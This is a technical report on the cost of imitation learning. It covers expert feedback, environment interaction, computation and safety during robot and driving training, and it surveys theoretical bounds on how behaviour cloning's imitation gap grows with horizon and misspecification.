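# The cost of interaction in imitation learning: how much practice and expert feedback a safe, capable policy needs

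## What does the learner have to work with, and which costs are counted?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acquires a skill by copying an expert. The expert may be a human driver, a person in a motion-capture suit or another program. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) treat training a small language model on the outputs of a larger one as imitation learning.

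The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns good behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, give two reasons to prefer imitation: nobody has to design the score, and the learner avoids costly exploration. How much exploration it avoids depends on what the expert provides and what the learner may try for itself.

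### A car learning from a driver

A car could learn to cross a town by copying a human driver. At each moment the car is in a *state*, which includes its position and speed, the road, and the traffic around it. It takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and a new state follows. The *transition* is the rule that produces the new state. It usually involves chance, since the same braking at the same junction can end differently depending on what a cyclist does. Each step has a *reward*, a number that is high for smooth, legal progress and low for a collision. One drive from start to finish is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has H = 6,000.

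A *policy*, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies the learner can represent. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the weights gives a policy in Π, and training picks one. The human driver also follows a policy, π_E, although nobody can write it down.

The *value* of a policy in a state, V, is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state to the end of the episode. The *action value*, Q, is the expected total reward from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards. For example, a human driver would brake when the light ahead turns amber. If braking has a Q of 0.9 under the driver's policy and accelerating has a Q of 0.6, then accelerating reduces the expected total reward by 0.3, even if the driver takes over immediately afterwards.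 J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π over a whole episode. The *imitation gap*, J(π_E) − J(π), is the amount by which the learned policy π falls short of the expert's policy π_E.

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, connects these quantities. Viano and colleagues build their algorithm on it:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi}\Big[\, V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h, \pi) \Big]$$

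The learner's total loss is the sum of the losses from each choice it makes in its own episode, measured using the expert's Q-values. Recordings of the expert contain no Q-values, and they show the states the expert reached, which may not be the ones the learner will reach.

Papers scale rewards differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, caps an episode's total reward at 1. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, allow up to 1 per step, so an episode of H steps can total H. A gap of 0.25 in total reward is a quarter of the maximum under Li's convention, but only about 0.004% of it under the per-step convention when H is 6,000.

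### What the expert can provide

The weakest form of help is a fixed set of *demonstrations*. For example, a car records states and actions while a person drives, and the driver gives no further help once training starts. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, treats learning from these recordings as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the policy learns to predict the driver's action from the state.

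An *action label* is more useful. During training, the learner reaches a state and asks the expert what to do there. It can ask about states that a good driver's recordings would rarely contain, such as a car halfway out of its lane. Li and Zhang distinguish an expert who labels every state in a drive from one who labels a single state on request. Single-state labelling is more flexible, since H requests, one per state, can label a full drive.

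*Q-values* are the strongest feedback. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, model the expert as an oracle that returns the expert's Q-value for any state and action the learner names. A label shows that the driver would brake, while Q-values also show how bad accelerating would be. If the expert always takes its highest-valued action, the learner can recover the label by asking for the Q-value of every available action, which takes a few more queries than asking for the label directly.

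Q-values are hard to obtain. A simulator can estimate them by playing out the rest of the episode many times, which takes computation. A human driver can say "I would brake here" but would struggle to say that accelerating is worse by 0.3. Viano and colleagues note that when the learner sees no rewards, it is unclear how it could estimate these values directly. The Q-value oracle is mostly useful in theory. If a task is hard even when the learner can request Q-values, it is at least as hard with only labels, which is why Jia and colleagues give the learner this oracle in their lower bound.

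### What the environment can provide

In *offline* imitation learning, the learner has only the recordings and no access to the environment. With *ordinary episodes*, the car starts where drives normally start and continues from whatever situations its actions lead to until the episode ends.

*Resets* let an episode begin partway through. Li separates two versions, neither of which includes the other. A local simulator can return the learner to any state it has already visited. A reset distribution supplies starting states from an outside source, and the states in the expert's demonstrations are a natural choice.

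With a *generative model*, the learner can choose any state and action, visited or not, and receive a sampled next state and reward. With *known dynamics*, a stronger assumption, the learner has the transition rule itself and can work out where any policy would lead without driving.

For a car, any access beyond ordinary episodes requires a simulator, because nobody can return a real vehicle to the instant before a skid. The ordering is also useful in proofs, because a generative model can simulate an ordinary H-step episode with H queries. A task that is exponentially hard with a generative model is therefore also exponentially hard with ordinary episodes alone.

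Viano and colleagues compare the main families of methods by what each gets from the expert and the environment, and by whether the learner sees rewards. The table includes inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's while training a policy to score well on that reward. It also includes AggreVaTe, a 2014 algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that learns from the expert's Q-values.

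| Setting | From the expert | From the environment | Rewards visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline imitation | Demonstrations | Nothing | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Episodes, or known dynamics | No, the learner infers a reward |
| Interactive imitation | Action labels on visited states | Episodes | No |
| Value feedback (AggreVaTe) | Q-values on visited states | Episodes | Only through the Q-values |
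| Reinforcement learning with expert advice | Answers to queries | Episodes | Yes |

### Three separate bills

The *expert cost* covers demonstrations and queries. Li and Zhang count each recorded state-action pair as 1 unit and each label given on request as C units, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. If each demonstration has H steps, the total is H × (number of demonstrations) + C × (number of labels). Ten recorded drives of 1,000 steps each therefore cost 10,000 units, the same as about 3,300 labels if C is 3. Li and Zhang acknowledge that this is a simplification. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel for a few seconds may provide a series of corrections at a lower cost than one who labels each moment separately.

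The *interaction count* covers every step the learner takes in the environment, real or simulated. Some authors count single steps and others count whole episodes, so two figures for the same experiment can differ by a factor of H, the number of steps per episode. Li knowingly ignores such factors because the theory is concerned only with whether the count grows like a power of H or exponentially. At H = 100, the cube of H is a million, while 2 to the power H has 31 digits. The factor of H still matters to anyone paying for real test drives.

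*Computation* is the processing needed to turn all this information into a policy. It can be prohibitive even when the other two requirements are small. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, distinguish cases where the data contain too little information from cases where the data contain enough but no feasible computation can extract it.

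STILE, an algorithm from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, saves on interaction and expert data but can require a great deal of computation. It assumes known dynamics, so it needs no interaction with the environment. It runs a tournament between every pair of policies in Π to find the one whose states and actions best match the expert's recordings. The number of recordings it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of Π. For a class of about a million policies, that logarithm is about 14, but the tournament has about 500 billion pairings, and neural network policy classes are far larger.

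The terms for these counts can mislead. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call an algorithm "computationally efficient" when the number of *interactions* it needs is polynomial in H. Jia and colleagues call the same kind of count *sample complexity*, and they state their lower bound on expert feedback in numbers of queries. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues then cite that bound as a limit on computationally efficient imitation. This usage makes some sense because every interaction with a simulator takes processor time. But the bound is on the number of queries the learner must make, which is exponential and would not shrink with a faster processor.

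### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A problem is *realizable* if the learner's class Π contains the expert's policy, which means that some setting of the weights would reproduce the expert in every state. Otherwise it is *misspecified*. Li and Jia and colleagues also call results "agnostic" if they do not assume that Π contains the policy they want to learn.

Misspecification often arises because the learner can't perceive everything the expert can. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that an autonomous car may be unable to recognise a police officer's wave at a junction, which a human driver understands. If it can't, the scenes with and without the wave look identical to the car, but the expert acts differently in each, so no policy based on the car's sensors can match the expert in both.

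Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect of such a mismatch in CARLA, a driving simulator. The usual expert in CARLA is a program with access to the simulator's internal data. It brakes for pedestrians the student's cameras cannot see, and it leaves small safety margins because it has the exact speed of every other vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues restricted this expert to what the student could perceive and made it more cautious in the dark and in heavy rain. They then trained the same student model on the same amount of data from each version of the expert. They tested the student on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes of about 2 km, where the driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. The student's score rose from 22.5 with the original expert to 34.1 with the modified one, while the expert's own score stayed the same.

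This is strong evidence that a good performer can be a poor teacher. However, the new expert was more cautious as well as less well informed, so the 11.5-point gain can't be attributed to the change in hidden information alone. On Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 m long, the gain was only 1.4 points. Short routes may leave less time for bad habits to do damage, but the experiment does not establish this.

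The learner's body can also differ from the demonstrator's, not just its senses. *Learning Slope-Adaptive Whole-Body Locomotion for Humanoid Robots in Roofing Construction* (2026) uses the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose limb proportions, joint limits and available movements differ from a person's, so software must convert each captured human motion to fit the robot's body. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, found that this conversion can introduce flaws that no physical robot can reproduce, such as feet that slide or sink into the floor and limbs that pass through each other. Their robot policies could still track most of the motions, but the flaws made the policies noticeably less robust, especially on long or fast sequences.

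A learner may be unable to reproduce a demonstration exactly even when its body matches the demonstrator's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing variation, so one may not be able to repeat exactly what was recorded on the other. Even with perfect sensing, a learner may be too small to match the expert, as when a compact language model imitates a much larger one.

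A learner that cannot copy the expert may still do as well, or nearly as well. A car that cannot read hand signals, for example, might wait for the junction to clear and lose a few seconds. In the construction behind Jia and colleagues' lower bound, the expert lies outside Π, but some policy in Π earns exactly the same total reward, and the difficulty is finding that policy.

### Where the imitation gap comes from

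Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the gap to three kinds of error. *Optimisation error* arises when training fails to find the best policy in Π, for instance because it ends with mediocre weights. *Finite-sample error* arises because a limited number of demonstrations gives only an imprecise estimate of the expert's policy. *Misspecification error* remains because Π does not contain the expert's policy.

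Their guarantee for STILE shows two of these side by side:

$$\text{imitation gap} \;\lesssim\; T\,\Delta_\Pi \;+\; T\,\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)\,/\,N}$$

The sign ≲ leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The analysis uses endless episodes in which each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, so T = 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon. The term with N is finite-sample error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The term with Δ_Π is misspecification error. Δ_Π is the distance from the expert to the nearest policy the learner can represent, measured by comparing how often the two produce each state-action pair. There is no term for optimisation error because the tournament tries every policy. A practical method that searches only part of Π also has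 optimisation error, which it can reduce with more computing or more practice.

More data or practice cannot shrink the misspecification term, because it depends only on the expert and on Π. Reducing it requires changing either Π, for example with a larger network or a better camera, or the expert, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

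## Why keep interaction with the environment to a minimum?

Practice can bring a policy closer to the best one in its class, but every step in a simulator uses computing power, and every step on a real machine takes time, causes wear and risks an accident. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives both as reasons to limit interaction. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but this does not reduce the damage an accident can do to a robot, so the two reasons need separate treatment.

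### The computing bill

Inverse reinforcement learning alternates between adjusting its learned reward and training the policy on it. The training step often means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every reward update. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) describes this as a nested loop whose inner part can make the method prohibitively slow.

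Ren and colleagues argue that much of this work is wasted. The best policy under a reward that is still being learned may behave nothing like the expert, and the next reward update can make it obsolete. In the worst case, the amount of search needed in a single round grows exponentially with H.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed the inner loop. It trained a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and used the classifier's output as the reward. After each classifier update, the policy took one improvement step instead of training to completion. GAIL needed very little expert data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, four short recordings totalling about 200 state-action pairs were enough to match the expert, while behaviour cloning on the same data did worse than random actions.

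GAIL used 25 million simulated steps on HalfCheetah, or about 125,000 for every recorded state-action pair, and 75 million on a simulated humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that this was comparable to what a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the expert from the true reward, so the demonstrations had replaced the reward without shortening the search for a good policy. With four recordings of Reacher, a simple arm task, GAIL used 10 million steps and did much worse than cloning.

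Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed learning up considerably. It mostly doesn't, according to the studies that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, review. The cloned policy typically gets worse early in training and loses most of its head start. Their explanation is that the reward still starts out random. One term in their bound on the imitation gap is

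$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\pi_1)\big) - \big(J_{r_1}(\pi_E) - J_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big)\Big]$$

where K is the number of training rounds, π₁ is the starting policy, r* is the true reward, r₁ is the starting reward, and the subscript on J shows which reward is in use. The bracket measures how badly the starting reward misjudges the difference between the expert and the starting policy. If r₁ is random, this can be large even when π₁ is good, and the remaining way to shrink the term is to increase K. Each extra round requires new episodes.

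Xu and colleagues therefore also initialize the reward from the cloned policy, scoring each action by the log probability the cloned policy gives it. On four of eight simulated control tasks, this reached near-expert performance in significantly fewer steps than existing methods. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining.

*ImpedanceMimic* (2026), which trains simulated bodies to reproduce recorded motions, uses 2 billion steps per run, even more than GAIL did. At 10 milliseconds a step, that is about 231 days of continuous movement. Because 8,192 copies of the environment run in parallel, a run with the simplest controller takes about four hours, with three runs sharing one graphics processor (GPU). The main benchmark and the additional experiments took about 1,400 GPU-hours.

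Training can take much less compute when the learner practises in a learned model of the simulator. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares its humanoid controller with SONIC, an earlier system that took about 21,000 GPU-hours to train. The new controller overtook SONIC's score after three hours on one GPU. That GPU was up to 5.5 times as fast, and SONIC had 2.3 times as much motion data, but the saving is still more than 500-fold after adjusting for both. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) reports a humanoid learning to walk on rough terrain in 0.77 minutes on four GPUs, which is 12.3 times faster than an earlier method on one GPU but only about three times faster per GPU.

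These results weaken the computational argument for limiting interaction, at least for similar tasks. But motion tracking is a favourable case because, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it has a reward that never changes and a recorded motion that gives the policy a target at every step.

### Time on a real robot

A physical robot can't be run as 8,192 parallel copies, so it has to learn within hours. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compiles the robot time reported for earlier systems. SERL, HiL-SERL, ConRFT and RL-100 all start from human demonstrations and continue with reinforcement learning on a real arm. HiL-SERL and ConRFT also use human corrections.

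| System and task | Demonstrations | Robot time | Variation in starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit-board insertion | 20 | 20 minutes | Arm, 10 × 10 cm |
| ConRFT, wheel insertion | 30 | 1 hour | Object, 2 cm |
| HiL-SERL, cable clipping | 20 | 1.25 hours | Object, 4 cm |
| RL-100, unscrewing | 31 | 8 hours | Object, 12.5 cm circle |
| RL-100, orange juicing | 109 | 31.5 hours | Object, 29 × 20 cm tray |

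The tasks differ and each team counts time in its own way, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. But the shortest times come from tasks that start almost the same way on every attempt. In a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, Ankile and colleagues found that HiL-SERL reached 94% success when the starting positions varied little and 2% when they varied widely.

Recorded robot time also understates how long a session takes. In the one session that Ankile and colleagues timed, recording 104 minutes of motion took about 5.2 hours because someone had to rearrange the objects between episodes.

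Robots spend some of their practice time on failed attempts. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a small arm move a cube into a tray and back, so that each task reset the other. They logged the time, joint movement and human help for every attempt. Over 51 minutes, failed attempts took 27% of the execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, a difference too small to be significant with so little data. The policies were already trained and did not change during the test, so these figures show the time lost to failure when no learning takes place. A policy at the start of training would presumably lose more.

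### Harm during training

A learner has to make mistakes before it can learn from them. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports how often simulated robots fell during training. A Go1, a four-legged robot, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and fell about 17,500 times in the equivalent of 44 hours of robot time, or once every nine seconds. Ant, a simulated four-legged body, fell about 37,600 times in 111 hours. A backup controller that takes over when the robot is close to falling reduced the Go1's count to 830, but training that controller had already caused 5,469 falls.

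Nobody would run plain PPO from scratch on a real Go1 for 44 hours, and Daneshmand and colleagues point out that more efficient methods have trained real robots in about 20 minutes. An imitation learner that starts from a cloned policy should also fall less often at first. But that policy may deteriorate early in training, as is typical in the work that Xu and colleagues review, so starting from it does not guarantee safe practice.

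A robot can also damage itself without an accident. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a physical four-legged robot that gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to move. The wear changed the structure of the feet, so the robot's body was slightly different by the end of training.

The figures for cars here come from simulation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a simulated racing car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. A real car making the same errors on a city street would drive onto the pavement.

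### The person watching

Real-world training usually relies on a human supervisor to prevent accidents. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the need for constant supervision limits how long training can run, because supervisors tire, react late and cost money.

The share of steps under human control, the usual measure of supervision, leaves out much of this burden. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), that share fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. But the operator had to step in when failure was imminent and still recoverable, so they had to watch the remaining steps too. Watching a nearly competent robot for a rare mistake may be harder than correcting one that fails often, though these figures don't measure difficulty.

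Supervisors also have to judge when not to help. Under the protocol in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator completes the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore, and takes over for a whole episode after five failures in a row. The paper acknowledges that operators can't follow it strictly in practice.

The person supervising a car as it learns to drive may also be riding in it. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) counts every crash during training in a driving simulator as a potential danger to the human supervisor.

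### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A recoverable mistake lowers the average reward, J. If a policy loses 0.3 of reward in one episode out of a hundred, J falls by 0.003, and better driving in other episodes can make up for it. This assumes that more episodes follow, but after a collision that destroys the car or kills someone, there may be no next episode in which to apply what was learned.

More practice means a greater chance of an irreversible accident. If each episode has a one in a thousand chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one in N episodes is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 63% after 1,000 episodes and over 99% after 5,000. A learner that improves with practice will do better than this, but only if it avoids an accident in the early episodes, when the risk is highest.

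Putting a limit on accidents in the training objective doesn't reliably prevent them. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the simulated Go1 using the algorithm CPO, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The rate settled at 0.96, and the robot fell more often in total than it did with PPO, which had no limit. The robot has to fall before the algorithm can learn to avoid falls.

Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on whether someone is there to reverse it. When Telrandhe and Sharma's arm knocked the cube out of reach, it could not continue until a person put the cube back. If the robot had been working alone, the session would have ended.

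### Does simulation remove the problem?

Training in a simulator avoids physical risk during training, because crashes there hurt nobody, and resets are instant. It can also save labour. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a simulator that took about one working day to build and served four robot tasks. For one of them, opening a drawer, a policy trained with 20 real demonstrations and about 11 hours of unattended computing succeeded more often in the real world than one trained only on 200 real demonstrations, which took about two working days to collect.

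Simulated interaction still requires computation, although the humanoid results suggest that the amount can be small. Simulation also doesn't speed up a human expert who labels states during training.

The harder problem is the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. *The Open Ant* reports that in early experiments with simulated training, policies learned to exploit the simulator's inaccuracies instead of learning behaviour that would work on the robot. More simulated practice can make this worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find errors that increase reward. *The Open Ant* notes that learning directly on hardware avoids this failure, because the policy learns from the real dynamics.

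A mismatch between simulation and reality does not always make a policy fail. Liao and colleagues varied friction, calibration errors and the position of the torso's centre of mass between simulated episodes, and their policy then controlled a real Unitree G1 through acrobatic movements. But a humanoid's main uncertainties are physical quantities that a designer can list and vary. A simulated town would also need realistic cyclists, drivers and police officers, and it is much less clear what to vary there. Simulation postpones the physical risk until the first real trials, when a well-trained policy should make far fewer mistakes.

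### What the learner can only find out by trying

However, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that cannot copy its expert still needs some interaction to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious.

Suppose two policies each disagree with a human driver in 1% of the recorded states. One brakes slightly early on empty roads, and the other misses an officer's signal and drives into the junction. If behaviour cloning counts only disagreements, the two policies get the same score. The recordings can't be used to compare their outcomes either, because the driver made neither mistake and so the recordings don't show what each one leads to.

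Through practice, a learner can also discover that part of the expert's method is useless to it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole but, without a sense of touch, can't insert it as deftly as a person. Copying the expert's approach to the hole perfectly gains little if the arm can't then insert the peg. The arm may need a slower approach that the expert never demonstrated.

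Known dynamics or an expert's Q-values can sometimes replace practice. A learner with neither has to try out its policies, but a real car can't safely make the mistakes that are most important to learn about, such as driving into a junction against an officer's signal.

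## How good can a policy get from demonstrations alone?

A learner with only demonstrations, here n recorded episodes, usually relies on behaviour cloning. When the actions come from a fixed list, training can simply count the policy's wrong guesses about what the expert did. More often it minimises the *log loss*,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

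where s and a are the recorded state and action at step h of episode i. A policy pays heavily for giving low probability to something the expert actually did. Language models train on the same objective, with the text so far as the state and the next word fragment, or token, as the action.

Nothing in this objective refers to the states the learner will reach once it is acting for itself.

### One slip and the rest of the episode

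Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this omission can cost. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step pays between 0 and 1. Let ε_h be the probability that the learner picks a different action at step h, in the states the expert visits there, and let ε be the average over all H steps. Until its first mistake the learner is in exactly the states the expert would be in, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step h is at most ε_h. After that, the worst possible outcome is that it earns nothing for the remaining H − h + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

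$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\varepsilon_h \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

The gap also can't exceed H, the most an episode can pay.

A car on a cliff road shows where the square comes from. It earns 1 point for each step on the road, but it slips on 1% of steps, and a slip sends it over the edge. Over 100 steps it collects 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 points on average, so it loses about 37. With a wall along the edge, the car loses one point per slip and carries on, so its average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. Both cars have the same error rate, so they would score the same on the behaviour cloning objective.

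At a 1% error rate, the bound εH² equals 100, the total for the whole episode, so it is loose. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the car on the cliff loses 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the distance nearly quadruples the loss.

The wall changes recoverability, which in this report means the reward lost if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. The loss is at most 1 point with the wall, but on the cliff it can be all the reward left in the drive, because the expert can't drive a car that has gone over the edge.

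### Can a cleverer offline method avoid the square?

Ross and Bagnell's bound does not settle whether behaviour cloning or the problem itself causes the loss to grow with H². They gave an example in which some policy with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration, so it would never pick that policy.

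They settled the question for *tabular* problems, which have a finite number |S| of states and where the learner stores a separate action for each state at each time step. Behaviour cloning then copies the expert wherever a recording covers that state at that step, and guesses elsewhere. On average, the chance of reaching a state that no recording covers at that step is at most about |S|/n. Substituting this for ε gives a gap of at most about |S|H²/n.

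No method can improve on this in the worst case. In the environment that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, the expert's action always leads to a new state drawn from the same distribution, and any other action leads to a dead state that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Most of the states are rare, with probability 1/(n+1) each, so the chance that n recordings all miss a particular rare state at a particular step is more than a third. A learner that lands in a missed state has to guess the expert's action. As in the cliff example, one mistake loses all the remaining reward, but here the rate of mistakes depends on how many states the recordings miss. The bound holds even for a learner that can query the expert as it learns.

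Knowing the dynamics does help. The algorithm MIMIC-MD splits the recordings in half and copies the expert in every state that the first half covers. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, counting only episodes that pass through an uncovered state. Because the dynamics are known, it can calculate the same frequencies for any policy, and it chooses its actions in the uncovered states to match the expert's estimated frequencies. Maximising likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising log loss, could not settle this choice, because every policy that copies the recorded actions has the same likelihood.

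With known dynamics and enough recordings, the gap falls to about |S|H^{3/2}/n. For 1,000 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants, reducing the gap to one step of reward takes about 10 million recordings without the dynamics and 1 million with them. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound of |S|H/n with known dynamics, or about 100,000 recordings in the same example. Their proof uses an environment where each episode stays in the state where it begins and only the expert's action earns reward. If no recording covers that state, knowing the dynamics doesn't help the learner identify the expert's action.

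### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the bound is much too pessimistic for the way people usually train policies.

In the simplest case the proof takes a few lines. Assume that Π is finite, that all its policies are deterministic and that it contains the expert's. For any policy in Π, let q be the chance that it disagrees with the expert *anywhere* in an episode the expert drives. If it never disagrees, its episode is the expert's episode and it loses nothing, so its gap is at most R·q, where R is the largest total reward an episode can pay. A policy with disagreement chance q agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). There are |Π| policies, so the chance that any policy this bad survives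 the recordings is at most |Π|e^(−qn). Setting that equal to a small failure probability δ gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; R\,q \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and H has disappeared. With a million policies and δ = 1%, about 1,840 recorded drives are enough to bring q down to 1%. The learner then loses at most 1% of R, whether the drives last a minute or an hour.

This is consistent with the cliff example. A car that slips on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a slip, so its q is 63%. Ross and Bagnell start from the per-step rate ε, so they have to allow for the worst case, in which the mistakes fall in different episodes and q is as large as Hε. Foster and colleagues bound q directly. Their argument already counts the whole episode as lost if the car slips, so what happens after the slip doesn't matter.

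Their main theorem covers the log loss, which also allows for policies that randomise. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes the learner produces and those the expert produces:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{o}\big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\big)^2$$

Here o runs over all possible episodes. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they never produce the same episode. For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most 4R times this distance, and training with the log loss brings the distance below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the optimiser stops with an excess log loss of ε per episode, this adds only about Rε to the gap.

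The result rests on several assumptions, and H comes back in a different way as each one fails.

The total reward has to stay within a range R that doesn't grow with H. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the gap grows linearly with H.

The policy class also can't become richer as episodes get longer. This condition is reasonable when the same network, with the same weights, acts at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, log |Π| is proportional to H and contributes another factor of H. The table shows how the gap grows with H for a deterministic expert and a fixed number of recordings.

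| | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | None | H |
| Up to 1 per step | H | H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues work in the bottom right-hand corner, and there the two results agree. Almost all practical systems belong in the left-hand column.

The gap shrinks like 1/n only if the expert is deterministic. If the expert randomises, the main term is √(σ² log|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, σ can be as large as H, so learning anything useful may take on the order of H² recordings, even with a shared policy. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general.

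Finally, the recordings have to be independent episodes of the expert acting in the learner's environment, and Π has to contain the expert's policy.

Even when all of this holds, longer tasks require more work from the expert. The n in these bounds counts whole episodes, each with H steps to record, so the expert's total work under Li and Zhang's accounting is still H × n.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying H from 50 to 500 on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and on the Atari game BeamRider, scaling rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. For a given number of recordings, the gap on Walker2d hardly changed as H grew. On BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. The imitators had the same network design as the experts, so the experiment satisfied realizability.

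In a third task, a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and the gap did grow with H. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer strings need a more complex expert, and so a larger Π. The expert network's weights also grew with H, which fits this explanation, but weight size is only an indirect measure of how rich a policy class has to be.

### When the class does not contain the expert

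The short proof works because the expert's policy is certain to match every recording. If Π does not contain that policy, it may contain no policy that matches them all. The learner then has to choose between imperfect policies, and how it scores them matters a great deal.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with an *approximation factor*, C:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi_E)\;+\;\text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}$$

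The minimum is the distance from the expert to the closest policy in Π. C is how many times further away the learner may end up, even with unlimited recordings. If total reward is at most 1, the resulting imitation gap is roughly the square root of the right-hand side. If the closest policy is at a squared distance of 0.0001 and C = 1, the learner's gap is about 1% of the maximum reward. If C equals the horizon H, the gap is about 10% at H = 100. At H = 10,000 the bound reaches the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing.

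For the plain log loss, C can be infinite. A policy that gives zero probability to a single action the expert took has infinite loss, so training rejects it even if it is otherwise nearly perfect. If every policy in Π gives each expert action at least 1/W of the probability the expert gives it, then C is about H log W / δ, where δ is again the failure probability.

The factor H appears because log loss adds up over steps. Suppose one policy matches the expert perfectly on 99 drives out of 100 and is badly wrong throughout the other, while a second policy is slightly wrong at every step of every drive. The first policy's bad drive adds a large loss at each of its H steps, so the two policies can have the same total loss. Minimizing log loss may select the second policy, even though the first produces the right drive 99% of the time and the second's small errors can add up until hardly any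 of its drives look like the expert's.

Rohatgi and colleagues can remove some of these factors with small changes to training. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and then choosing between them removes the dependence on δ. If the learner can see the expert's action probabilities, as it can when a small language model imitates a large one, including them in the objective removes W. The factor H remains. They prove that any method that fixes the policy one step at a time, for example by minimising a separate loss for each step, must have C of order H in some problem. In the problem used for the proof, however, the closest policy is at a squared distance of only 2^(−H), so H times that distance is still negligible. This makes the result weaker evidence against per-step methods in general than it first appears. The evidence against the log loss itself is stronger, because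 they also construct cases where that distance is not tiny and the factor of H substantially increases the error.

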